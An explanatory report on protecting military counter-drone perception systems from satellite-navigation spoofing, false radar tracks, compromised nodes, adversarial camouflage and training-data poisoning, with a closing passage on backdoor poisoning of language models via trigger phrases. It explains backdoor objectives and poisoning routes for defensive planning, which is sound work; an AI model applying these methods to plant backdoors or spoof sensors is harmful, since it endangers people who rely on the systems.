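# Protecting Military AI Perception from Spoofing, Data Poisoning and False Tracks

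## What the perception system does and what its output is used for

Armed forces use perception systems to learn what is around a unit, ship or base. Sensors collect radar echoes, camera images, radio transmissions and satellite-navigation signals. Software, which increasingly uses machine learning, turns these into a list of objects, each with a position, motion and identity. Both people and weapons act on this list. Perception covers every step up to and including producing the list. Authorisation is the decision, made by a person or by applying a rule, to permit an action based on it.

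An adversary can try to cause a wrong action by interfering at different stages of the system. Spoofing feeds a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real. Data poisoning alters a model's training data so that the model later produces wrong outputs. A track is a running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity, and track injection adds a track to the shared picture for an object that does not exist. A defence at one stage often gives no protection at the next.

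Defence against small drones is a good example of these stages because the whole chain, from radar echo to weapon, can fit on one site. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Detect, track, identify, defeat* (2022), the Corps' system for protecting its bases combines a radar and an optical sensor on a tower with a passive radio detector. Machine-learning software analyses the data continuously and alerts the person on duty to suspicious activity. The Corps had owned all three kinds of sensor for years, but round-the-clock cover used to take a Marine's full attention, whereas the person on duty now starts from the software's alert.

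Such systems are spreading. The Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 Enhances Counter-UAS Capability* lists 13 networked sensors and seven systems for disrupting or neutralising drones, all delivered to the southern US border within four months. Military officials told CBS News in September 2026 that a high-energy laser had brought down 11 drones in under two weeks (*Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*).

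### A base-defence post

A hypothetical post on the edge of an air base has a radar, a visible-light and infrared camera, a passive radio receiver, and a satellite-navigation receiver that supplies the post's position and the time. It exchanges tracks with six similar posts. A neural network classifies the objects, and an officer authorises any response. The equipment is ordinary. The *LIDS Family of Systems Brochure* from SRC, which makes such equipment, describes radar, radio direction finding and a camera connected through a command system that produces a single air picture.

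A small drone is now approaching this post, and each sensor measures something different about it. The radar measures distance, bearing and closing speed, but with some difficulty, because small drones reflect little radar energy and often fly slowly. A filter that removes slow-moving returns may therefore fail to separate the drone from the background, as *A Variational Message Passing Framework for Multi-Sensor Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) explains. Relaxing the filter on a traditional air-defence radar clutters the display with false positives, according to Watling and Bronk (2024) in *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI.

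The radio receiver picks up the drone's link to its operator. It can give a bearing, often the type of drone and sometimes the operator's location, but it cannot detect a drone that flies a programmed route without transmitting. The camera shows shape and heat, but only at short range and with a clear line of sight, and fog, rain or dust quickly degrades its image. Watling and Bronk therefore recommend cueing, in which a sensor with wide coverage supplies a rough bearing and a camera with a laser rangefinder turns to it and measures precisely. This is efficient, but the camera examines only what another sensor has detected.

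The system timestamps every measurement. If the drone is flying at 20 metres per second, a clock error of half a second misplaces it by 10 metres. An error in the post's own position shifts every object on its list. The software then compares the strength of each return with a threshold and records a detection when the return exceeds it. Lowering the threshold makes the software less likely to miss the drone but causes more false detections from noise and birds.

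### How the tracker works

Each detection captures an object at a single moment, so the tracker links detections over time. It usually does this with some form of Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting where an object should be and correcting that prediction with a new measurement. *Stereo Vision for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection, Tracking, and Motion Control* (2020) uses one to estimate a drone's position, velocity and acceleration.

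Suppose the tracker's last estimate puts the drone 1,000 metres away, closing at 20 metres per second, and the radar looks again after two seconds. The prediction is 1,000 − 2 × 20 = 960 metres. The radar measures 940. The difference between measurement and prediction, here −20 metres, is the innovation. How far the tracker moves towards the measurement depends on how much uncertainty it assigns to each side. With a standard deviation of 10 metres for the prediction and 20 for the radar, the weight on the innovation, known as the gain, is

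$$K = \frac{10^2}{10^2 + 20^2} = 0.2,$$

and the updated distance is 960 + 0.2 × (−20) = 956 metres. The uncertainty shrinks from 10 metres to about 9. A full filter also raises its estimate of the closing speed a little, since the drone turned up nearer than expected.

The tracker uses the same numbers to decide which detections belong to the track. An innovation should have a standard deviation of √(10² + 20²), about 22 metres. A tracker that accepts anything within three standard deviations would take a detection between roughly 893 and 1,027 metres and leave one at 700 metres for another track or a new one. This acceptance region, called the gate, tests only whether a detection is plausible, so a false echo at 930 metres passes as easily as a real one. Detecting the false echo requires other evidence, such as statistical tests on a long run of innovations.

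Starting a track calls for some patience, because noise produces stray detections all the time. Under the rule in *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2026), the tracker needs three matching detections within four consecutive scans. Three hits in a row will do, and so will three hits with one miss between them. Let $p$ be the chance that a matching detection turns up on any later scan, and treat the scans as independent. After one detection, the chance that the rule establishes a track is

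$$p^2 + 2p^2(1-p).$$

For noise with $p$ = 0.05, this comes to 0.7%. For a real drone that the radar detects four times in five, it is about 90%, and for a transmitter that supplies a matching false echo on every scan, it is 100%. These values of $p$ are only illustrative, but any rule of this kind separates persistent detections from brief ones, which shows whether an object is real only if nobody is producing detections on purpose. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) makes a similar point about track scoring, a more refined method that weighs the likelihood of each detection, saying that it helps against natural errors but provides minimal security.

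Tracking engineers use "false track" for a track that results from a false alarm or from a detection matched to the wrong object. *Label Hijacking in Track Consensus-Based Distributed Multi-Target Tracking* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2026) reserves "spoofed track" for one that an attacker injects. The distinction matters for design. The drone tracker in the 2020 stereo-vision work selected its longest-lived track for aiming, because tracks that arise from noise soon vanish. That rule would favor a spoofed track that an attacker keeps alive.

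The tracker also needs a rule for dropping tracks. *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) classes each track as tentative, accepted, confirmed or terminated according to how many recent cycles produced a matching measurement, and outputs only confirmed tracks. A track needs more matching measurements to become confirmed than to stay confirmed, so a confirmed track can survive a few missed scans. During those scans, the position on the screen is a prediction with no new observation behind it. The number of tracks can also be limited. In the radar-management work just cited, once every track slot is full, a new object cannot be tracked until an old track ends, so enough false tracks could keep a real drone off the list.

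### From track to decision

Each post fuses the data from its own sensors. It matches the radar track with the radio bearing and the camera image, and if they agree, it records a single object with a distance, a transmission and a shape. Posts also combine their results with one another. They share tracks because, as Calatrava and colleagues note, sending all raw measurements to a central processor is often impractical. A message typically carries an object's estimated position and motion and a label for it, so the receiving post cannot re-examine the echo from which its neighbour built the track.

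The neural network then classifies the object. Shape is of limited help because many drones look alike and carry different loads on different days. Watling and Bronk recommend combining silhouette with radio emissions and flight profile. A drone that hovers for a long time and transmits steadily is probably observing, while one that transmits constantly on a fixed course at low altitude is probably a piloted attack drone heading for a target. Classifying a drone does not establish whose it is. Larger aircraft can identify themselves by answering a coded radio challenge, but most small drones lack the payload capacity or power for the equipment.

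Misidentification is common even without an enemy's help. During one exercise that Watling and Bronk observed, a counter-drone system classified friendly troops' personal radios as drones and promptly took down all the squadron's communications. An adversary can also exploit the defenders' habits. By their account, Iran's Revolutionary Guard sent an attack drone to a base in Jordan along the path of returning American drones, and US air defenders presumed it was friendly. They misidentified a real object whose position on the screen may have been accurate.

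The display shows the officer confirmed tracks, each with a class and usually some measure of confidence. Action on these tracks follows a sequence that *Defensive Counter-Air Operations* (Schmidt and Pronk, 2021) sets out for NATO air defence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. To "fix" an object means to identify it. Approval comes at the "target" step, after classification and identity are checked again, and is subject to the applicable law and the rules of engagement. The officer therefore exercises judgement, but mostly on information that the perception system has already selected, merged and labelled. Deciding what an officer or a rule may authorise on weak evidence is part of designing the authorisation process.

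In February 2026, US border officials near El Paso fired a high-energy laser at a party balloon they had taken for a cartel drone, according to The Independent's *How a party balloon sparked a feud between the FAA and Pentagon*, which relies on other outlets and unnamed sources. The aviation authority closed the city's airspace and reopened it the next day. The Transportation Secretary, quoted in The New Republic's *El Paso Airport Closed After Military Shot Down Random Party Balloon*, instead spoke of a cartel drone incursion. If the press account is right, nobody had deceived a sensor; a real object was misclassified, and the authorisation that followed did not catch the error.

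### Integrity, authenticity, freshness and truth

A network like that of the seven posts depends on cryptography for much of its security, but it is easy to overestimate what cryptography does. Four properties of a message need separate names.

| Property | Meaning | A message that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has altered the message since the sender signed it | A track whose position someone changed on its way between posts |
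| Authenticity | The message comes from the claimed sender | A track that a stranger sends in a neighbouring post's name |
| Freshness | The message is recent enough to act on | Yesterday's genuine track, which someone recorded and sent again |
| Truth | The content matches the world | A track of a drone that does not exist |

A digital signature lets the receiving post check both the integrity and the authenticity of a message. The sending post uses a private key to compute a short code from the message, and the receiving post checks the code with the matching public key. If anyone changes a single digit or signs with another key, the check fails. The message also needs a way to show freshness, such as a signed timestamp or sequence number.

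Suppose post 4 now reports a quadcopter 2,300 metres to its north-east, heading for the base, at 21:04:10. Post 1 receives the message a second later, with a valid signature and the correct time. But the echo at post 4 came from an adversary's transmitter, and there is no quadcopter. The message has integrity, authenticity and freshness, but it is false. Stronger encryption or a longer key would not help, because the cryptography does not test whether the reported object exists.

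A report can also be true without any proof of who sent it, as when a sentry phones from an unknown number about a real drone. A system that discards everything unsigned will discard this report.

Truth also differs in kind from the rest. A signature check gives a yes or a no, but a post can only estimate whether a track matches the world, using other sensors, other posts and what is physically possible. Hallyburton and Pajic build their method on such an estimate, which they call trust. They define it by whether information is consistent with physical laws and the true state of the environment, and express it on a scale from 0 to 1.

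### Outsiders and insiders

An outsider without valid keys can transmit radio signals, shine light, fly a decoy, or record and resend messages. He can also write a false track in the network's format, but every post will reject it because it lacks a signature. He therefore has to attack through the sensors, which accept whatever energy reaches them before the post signs its conclusions. Hallyburton and Pajic list physical attacks on sensing among those that circumvent key-based protection entirely.

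An insider has valid keys, perhaps because he captured a post or took control of its software. Such a post is called a compromised node. In Hallyburton and Pajic's model, the insider can add false objects to the node's data and remove or shift real ones. The wider list of threats also includes a false report of the node's own position. Keys do not prevent these attacks, because the insider appears to every other node as a legitimate member. The false objects may also move plausibly over time, so the receiving nodes cannot rely on unrealistic movement to detect them.

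Calatrava and colleagues use the term "compromised node" more broadly, for any node whose communication channel an attacker controls. If messages are signed, an attacker who controls the channel without having the keys can delay, block or replay them, but cannot forge new ones.

A message from a deceived post and one from a compromised post may look identical to post 1. Both can carry a valid signature and a recent time while reporting a drone that isn't there. If an outsider has deceived only post 4's radar, its camera still records an empty sky, and a request for a second look could settle the matter. If an insider controls post 4, he can supply a matching camera report, so post 1 needs evidence from another source.

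## Which attacks to plan for

A threat model lists the ways an adversary could make a system fail and estimates how hard each would be to carry out and how much harm it would do. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study by the US research organisation RAND, sets out what such an assessment should establish: whether the adversary wants to interfere with the mission, what he can plausibly do to the system's outputs, what resources he would need, and what the defender could do about it and with what resources.

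The adversary gains if the base-defence post misses a drone, wastes the officer's attention on drones that do not exist, or shoots down a friendly one. The attacks he can carry out, and the resources they require, differ from one input to the next.

### The post's inputs

| Input | Who could reach it | Access and knowledge needed | Effect | How long it could stay unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
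| Satellite navigation | An outsider with a transmitter in range | The public signal format | Wrong position, wrong time | Seconds for a sudden jump, hours for a slow drift |
| Radar echoes | An outsider with a transmitter in the beam | The radar's frequency and pulse pattern | False tracks, or noise that hides real ones | Until another sensor looks |
| Laser rangefinder, if fitted | An outsider with a clear line of sight | Wavelength and pulse timing | Wrong distance to one object | Until someone compares it with the radar's distance |
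| Camera image | Anyone who can fly or paint an object | None for a decoy, some knowledge of the model for a tailored pattern | Wrong class, or no detection | Minutes for a decoy, indefinitely for a missed object |
| Radio emissions | An outsider with a transmitter | The kind of signal that drones use | A false bearing or drone type | Until the camera finds an empty sky |
| Training data | A supplier, a labeller or a contributor to a public image collection | Access months before the post opens | General errors, or a backdoor | Months or years |
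| Software and model files | A supplier, a maintainer or an intruder in the update system | Permission to change files | Almost anything, including erased tracks | Until someone verifies the files |
| Clock | An outsider through satellite navigation, an insider through the network | The post's source of time | Moving objects in the wrong place | Hours, if the shift is slow |
| Tracks from the other six posts | An insider | Control of a post and its keys | False, missing or displaced tracks | Until an independent observation contradicts them |

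The last column holds judgements about this hypothetical post, not measurements.

Satellite navigation is the easiest of these to reach from outside. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) points out that civil signals are unencrypted and that a receiver will accept a false signal only slightly stronger than the true one. Encrypted military signals are much harder to imitate, but a jammer can still drown them out. Because the post never moves, unlike a ship or a drone, engineers can survey its position once and set an alarm for any other reading. There is no equally simple check on time. If a false signal leaves the position unchanged but slowly sets post 4's clock back, posts 1 and 4 will place the same moving drone in different spots, and the fusion software may list it as two.

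False radar echoes are harder for an adversary to produce, because the false pulse has to match the radar's own. Zhang and colleagues discuss this for synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed image of the ground from a moving aircraft or satellite. Equipment that records and retransmits the radar's pulses could put false information anywhere in the image and deceive human analysts as well as software, but it has to track the sensor very accurately. Tracking is less of an obstacle with a base radar, which stays in one place.

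Poisoned training data is the hardest attack to connect with its effect, because the adversary may act long before anyone installs the post. The poisoning may create a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when the model's input contains a trigger the adversary chose. Ordinary acceptance tests will not reveal the backdoor, because the testers never show the model the trigger.

Altered software can reach even a system that has no internet connection. Shrestha and colleagues report that a virus infected US Predator and Reaper drone systems at Creech Air Force Base in 2011. It spread on removable drives between classified and public networks that were kept separate, and it survived repeated attempts to remove it. The virus recorded pilots' keystrokes, but a changed model file could have arrived by the same route.

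Attacks that are rare but slow to surface can matter more than frequent ones. In an invented example, navigation interference reaches the post 50 times a year and the staff notice it after two minutes each time, so the post spends 100 minutes a year unknowingly working with false data. If there is also a one-in-50 chance that its classifier contains a backdoor that would stay hidden all year, the expected time spent using a backdoored classifier is 8,760 hours divided by 50, or about 175 hours. A backdoor does harm only when someone presents the trigger, but planners who ranked attacks by frequency alone would overlook it.

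### Navigation interference in the Middle East and the Baltic

Wars and border incidents have produced far more public evidence about satellite navigation than about any other input in the table. Gaur, in *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*, cites an estimate by the UN's disarmament research institute that spoofing in civil aviation rose by 500% between January and August 2024. On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel began striking Iran, interference disrupted more than 1,100 commercial ships, according to figures from the shipping-intelligence firm Windward reported in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026). Some ships' navigation systems wrongly showed them at airports or at a nuclear power plant. By 3 March, another firm had logged 1,735 interference events, most lasting three to four hours, that affected 655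 vessels.

The interference continued in June, when jamming affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz, according to an expert witness at a British parliamentary hearing (*Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, The National, 2026). A former head of UK Space Command told the same hearing that 3,000 systems in an army brigade rely on space. An attack on satellite navigation may therefore affect several of the post's safeguards at once.

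The source of the interference is less clear than its scale. The National describes Iran as the main source, while analysts quoted in The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* also suspected the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, since interference can protect a coast from satellite-guided weapons. No military had acknowledged responsibility when Jacobs wrote *GPS is getting jammed in the Strait of Hormuz*, and Western analysts thought US forces were probably also using interference to protect their own bases. A post on a defended base should expect some interference from its own side.

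Jamming typically made ships appear in clusters, often in places no ship could be. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) describes a subtler pattern off the United Arab Emirates on 10 March, when ships falsely appeared to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. Analysts at the tracking service MarineTraffic identified the false movements by comparing them with other simultaneous movements and with the headings that the ships reported. Ships usually take their heading from a compass, so the false satellite signal had not altered it.

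In the Baltic, the claims concern drones as well as ships. In May 2026 a Lithuanian official said that Russia had increased the number of spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, its territory between Lithuania and Poland, from three in early 2025 to 36, with a reach of 450 kilometres. Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* notes that Moscow has often denied such accusations. LB.ua's *У Литві заявили що Росія може підміняти GPS-сигнали до 450 км* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same announcement, says the estimate came from disruption to aircraft position broadcasts.

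That origin matters to anyone on the ground. Navigation signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits a transmitter's reach. With both antenna heights in metres, the distance in kilometres is roughly

$$d \approx 4.12\left(\sqrt{h_1} + \sqrt{h_2}\right).$$

For a transmitter 50 metres up, this gives about 440 kilometres to an airliner at 10,000 metres, close to the Lithuanian figure. The distance falls to about 160 kilometres for a drone at 1,000 metres and about 42 kilometres for a receiver on a 10-metre mast. The base-defence post should therefore plan mainly for transmitters that are nearby or airborne. Drones and aircraft approaching the base can pick up interference from much farther away.

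Some of those drones have ended up in the wrong country. Lithuania says that Russia uses spoofing to steer Ukrainian strike drones into NATO airspace, according to *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026). A drone struck a Latvian oil depot on 7 May. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 shot down another, believed to be Ukrainian, over Estonia. The next day a drone sent people in Vilnius into shelters and closed the airport. The claim that Russia steers the drones goes further than the public evidence. The antenna count and the range show that Russia could throw a drone off course, but a drone that has lost its position may also drift across a border without anyone directing it there.

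Either way, the sensor data a defender in Estonia sees would pass most checks. The drone is real, the radar and camera agree about it, and its track is accurate, because the false signal went into somebody else's receiver. To avoid the wrong response, the defender has to know whose drone it is and why it is there.

### Painted trucks and tyres on wings

Physical deception of image recognition is also being used outside the laboratory. In June 2026, photographs showed Russian trucks in occupied Ukraine covered in black-and-white stripes. Experts quoted in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* believe the stripes are meant to confuse the software that helps Ukrainian drones find targets. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, explained that the paint makes a truck look unlike the images used to train the classifier. He expected any one design to work only briefly, because the Ukrainians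 could retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. The Russians could then change the pattern. A later photograph showed swirls.

Russia has laid tyres on the wings of parked aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. Russian forces have also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at their bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete.

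None of these reports measures an effect, and nobody has published how often a drone's software missed a striped truck compared with a green one. Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) points out that the paint does nothing against thermal sensors and makes a truck more conspicuous to a human operator. It also shows that such questions are hard to settle even after a war. The British navy's 1918 analysis found that enemies attacked painted ships in 1.47% of sailings and unpainted ships in 1.12%, but that 43% of the painted ships hit by torpedoes sank, compared with 54% of the unpainted ones.

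There is even less public evidence for the other inputs. The evidence on poisoned training data, nodes that send false data, and the effect of a shifted clock on a tracker comes from experiments and simulations.

### RAND's tests of adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack, in the narrow sense, is an input designed to make a neural network err. Zhang and colleagues asked whether an adversary could use such attacks to hide a valuable object from a force that searches with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. They left out decoys. They also left out attacks that change the data inside the defender's network, reasoning that an intruder with that much access could do worse things.

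One experiment tested how much an attacker needs to know about a model. A small classifier labelled 73% of test images correctly. An attacker with a complete copy of it cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who had neither the training data nor the design, and had to build a substitute model from their own data, still cut it to 18%. Keeping the model secret therefore preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. However, the attacker could change every pixel of a tiny image, which nobody can do to a camera's image from outside the camera.

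Researchers drove a Jeep into the desert with printed patterns attached, filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet, and ran three object detectors on the video. The attacker was assumed to have full knowledge of the models. The patterns had reduced detection almost to zero when they were inserted digitally. In the field, they confused the detectors at lower altitudes but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve them. The researchers estimated that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field to work from a realistic surveillance distance.

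The study also argues that at 30 frames per second, even a pattern that works on 99% of video frames would let the detector find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, enough for "a clever processing algorithm" to build a track. But under the rule that requires three detections in four consecutive scans, with $p$ = 0.01 per frame, only about 0.03% of those detections would lead to a track, or roughly one track every three hours. The calculation also assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, although neighbouring frames look almost the same. To use such rare detections, a tracker would need a rule that counts detections over more frames, and that rule would admit more noise.

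Cruder methods did well in the other tests. For radar, the researchers simulated a small metal corner reflector on top of each vehicle, which lowered the model's score on a standard 0-to-100 measure of detection accuracy from 57 to 32. Retraining with such reflectors in the images brought the score back to 56. For voice recordings, a calculated disturbance reduced correct identification of the speaker from 82% to 70%, while added static reduced it to 56% and a lower sampling rate reduced it to 32%. This comparison is a little unfair to the calculated attack, which its inventors had aimed at transcription software, but it still supports the study's main conclusion that an adversary often has cheaper and better options than an adversarial attack.

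### The dispute over priorities

Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for a NATO air-power centre, calls adversarial attacks a tangible threat. He argues that random noise rarely takes the exact form that fools a classifier, but a military adversary has the time and ability to construct it, and militaries most want to use AI where the enemy controls much of the surroundings. The essay cites laboratory results and road signs altered with stickers, but no battlefield case. DARPA, the US defence research agency, considers the operational risk largely unknown because such attacks have not been shown in operational settings. Its SABER programme, begun in 2025, is building a team to assess military AI systems by attacking them.

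Much of the disagreement is about what to infer from the lack of battlefield cases. RAND's field test offers a physical reason for that lack, which is that patterns must be large and close to the camera to work. This reason applies well to the post. If the camera has a two-degree field of view and its image is 1,920 pixels wide, a quadcopter 40 centimetres wide covers about 22 pixels across at one kilometre, too few to show a fine pattern. At 100 metres it covers about 220, but a quadcopter flying at 20 metres per second would reach the camera five seconds later.

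Events since the RAND study have supported its view of which methods attackers would choose. Russia's tyres and stripes cost little, and nothing public suggests that anyone designed them to fool a particular model. Interference with navigation has been far more common than either. But the study judged it infeasible to put an adversarial pattern in a moving vehicle's camouflage paint, and Russia has now painted whole trucks to defeat classifiers. If the paint works, a drone's software will miss the truck, and it will matter little to the operator that the method was ordinary deception.

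Human review can remove a false alarm far more easily than it can recover a missed object. When there is too much video for people to watch, they look mainly at what the software has flagged, so they may never see a striped truck that it missed, even though they would recognise it. This limit remains even if a human always authorises strikes, as Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-innovation initiative, told RFE/RL.

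Jamming may also make classifiers more attractive targets. Federico Mantellassi, a researcher at the UN institute, told UN News that militaries justify putting AI into weapons partly because a drone without a radio link must navigate and select targets alone. As more drones select their own targets, an adversary gains more by misleading their classifiers.

On present evidence, the post's designers should prepare first for navigation interference, decoys and misidentified friendly drones. They should also test tailored patterns, but not give them the largest share of the budget. RAND's reassuring finding does not apply to false tracks, because the study examined only hiding. It also does not cover altered software or a compromised post, where the adversary already has the access that the study assumed he lacked.

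### Attacks and the layers that should catch them

| Attack | Strongest public evidence | Layer that should catch it | What should give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| False navigation signal | Conflict: the Gulf and the Baltic, 2026 | Monitoring of each sensor's health | A fixed post that appears to move |
| Shifted clock | Laboratory measurements; navigation spoofing in conflict offers a route | Protection of clocks and timestamps | Disagreement with a local clock or with other posts |
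| False radar or laser return | Technical analysis; RAND did not test it | Comparison of sensors of different kinds | An echo with no matching shape or heat |
| Decoy | Conflict: painted aircraft and submarines, effect unmeasured | Comparison of sensors of different kinds | The right outline with the wrong heat or radar return |
| Pattern that misleads a classifier | Conflict: painted trucks, effect unmeasured; field test: RAND's Jeep | Rejection of inputs unlike the training data | An object that radar tracks but the classifier cannot place |
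| Poisoned training data | Laboratory experiments | Checks on the training data | Images of unknown origin, or labels that do not fit |
| Altered software or model | Real infection: US drone systems, 2011, with no reported change to sensor data | Signatures verified at start-up | A file that does not match its signature |
| Lying node | Simulations | Rules for accepting tracks from other nodes | A drone that posts with a clear view do not detect |
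| Friendly drone pushed off course | Conflict: the Baltic states, 2026, with Russia's intent disputed | Separate authorisation of any action | A flight path or owner that does not fit an attack; the sensors themselves agree |

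## Checking the training data

The classifier at the base-defence post learned from labelled images to tell drones from birds. Training adjusted its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers matched the labels. An adversary who changes enough of those images or labels can change what the classifier reports. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) gives official advice on preventing this. The US National Security Agency wrote it with other US agencies and with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency's announcement of the guidance, lists the defence industry and owners of national security systems among the intended readers.

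### How corrupted data gets in

Attackers can tamper with public image collections. Many of these collections are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains expire. Anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the listed images, and everyone who downloads the collection afterwards gets the replacements. NSA puts the cost of controlling enough of a collection to poison it at roughly $1,000, or as little as $60 for COYO-700M. Attackers can also poison data from sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages on a known schedule, twice a month, so a false edit made shortly beforehand can enter the copy before volunteers remove it. By one industry analysis, an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

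Developers also buy images, labels and trained models. *DeBackdoor* (2025) lists data-provider companies and outsourced training among the services developers rely on. A labelling contractor can do harm without altering any images, for example by marking quadcopters as birds. A bought model retains the effects of the data it was trained on. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US research programme TrojAI, describes early work in which a backdoor in an image classifier survived after developers adapted the classifier to a new task.

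Field recordings look more like what the post will see, but the enemy may have influenced them. He may have planted the footage on a captured memory card, and he can also stage scenes in front of the defender's own cameras. Developers fill gaps with synthetic images, which they render from 3D models or produce with image generators. Tampering with one 3D model of an aircraft corrupts every image rendered from it.

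Retraining gives the enemy another opportunity to influence the training data. For example, Ukraine may need to retrain its classifiers on pictures of Russia's striped trucks, but Russia chooses how those trucks look.

### Lower accuracy and hidden triggers

Crude poisoning makes a model less accurate. If a contractor mislabels a fifth of the quadcopters in the training images, the classifier will probably miss more of them, and the developer will notice when testing it on images kept out of training. This check works only if the test images come from a source the contractor could not access.

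To plant a backdoor, an attacker typically adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some training images and changes their labels to a class of his choice. The model learns to associate the trigger with that class. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, write the attacker's aim as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{trigger}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x_{\text{trigger}}), y_{\text{target}})\big].$$

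Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $f_\theta(x)$ for its answer to image $x$, and $\ell$ for the penalty when that answer differs from the label. The first term is the average penalty on ordinary images, which an honest developer also minimises. The second is the average penalty on images with the trigger when the model doesn't give the attacker's chosen answer, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts.

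*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) explains that a successfully backdoored model has low error on both the poisoned training set and clean images it has never seen. Researchers therefore also report the attack success rate, which is the percentage of inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class. A defender cannot measure this rate without knowing the trigger.

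NSA suggests that a slow decline in performance probably reflects drift, meaning that real conditions have gradually moved away from the training data, while an abrupt change more likely indicates an attack. This rule suits crude poisoning, but it does not help with a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet or with an enemy who shifts the retraining data a little each month.

### Experiments on object detectors

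Most backdoor research concerns classifiers that give one label to a whole image. Object detectors must also locate each object, and *DETOUR* (2026) says they have received less attention because of this added complexity. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes backdoor research on detectors as still at an early stage.

The effects would still matter to the post. *BadDet+* (2026) traces the subject to 2022 work by Chan and colleagues, which defined attacks that make a detector report nonexistent objects, misclassify real ones, or miss them.

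Later researchers used real objects as triggers instead of digital patches, including a particular T-shirt and a basketball. Making a backdoor work in the physical world is difficult, however. *BadDet+* cites evidence that backdoors trained with artificial triggers often fail on real objects such as traffic signs. RAND's printed patterns also stopped working at a distance. A backdoor may be less sensitive to distance, because the attacker can train the model to respond to something large and plain, but the experiments with clothing and balls do not show that it would work on a drone a kilometre away.

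Some attacks leave every label correct, so comparing labels with images would not reveal them. *CIS-BA* describes one that makes objects disappear from a detector's output. Poisoned training data can also affect trackers. *TSBA*, a study of neural networks that follow an object through video, placed triggers on both the object and the background in training frames, which significantly degraded three families of tracker. The Kalman filter in the post's tracker does not learn from images, so this attack would not affect it directly.

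### Experiments on radar images

Radar images are grainy because an effect called speckle multiplies the brightness of each point by a random factor. A faint trigger is hard to tell from this grain, and defences designed for photographs often flag the grain as an attack. Hou and colleagues studied this problem using MSTAR, a standard set of radar images of ten vehicle types. They divided the images among ten simulated sites that trained one model together. Each site kept its images and sent only its changes in the model's weights to a central server, which averaged the changes. Malicious sites added a small bright trigger to some of their images and gave those images a false label.

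| Malicious sites out of ten | Accuracy, plain averaging | Attack success, plain averaging | Accuracy, with the new defence | Attack success, with the new defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.8% | 85.2% | 93.4% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 88.6% | 95.6% | 93.5% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 83.5% | 98.6% | 88.4% | 10.2% |

Without any attack, plain averaging reached about 95% accuracy. One malicious site lowered accuracy by roughly two percentage points, which a developer could put down to chance, yet it still controlled the model's answer for most triggered images. Three malicious sites lowered accuracy by more than 11 points, enough to raise suspicion in an ordinary test.

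The new defence looks for patterns where the sites' changes disagree, trains the model on images with realistic speckle, and reduces or removes the influence of sites that behave erratically. With one malicious site, attacks still succeeded 35.2% of the time against a simpler method that takes the median of the changes. All the triggers were digital. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of deceptive reflectors, notes that nobody had physically demonstrated an attack on such radar systems, and that the "physical" attacks in the literature were simulations.

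Training across sites also makes the images harder to inspect, which the table does not show. The MSTAR training set has only 2,814 images, so one person could look at all of them in about eight hours, at ten seconds each. Nobody at the centre can do this when the images stay at ten separate sites. Looking might not be enough anyway. *CMo-IABA* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a search algorithm to find radar-image triggers that succeed often and change the image little, and requires the backdoored model to classify ordinary images much as a clean one does. The paper reports better results than five earlier attacks on six types of model.

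### The number of poisoned examples

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large training set dilutes a small amount of poison in language models. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

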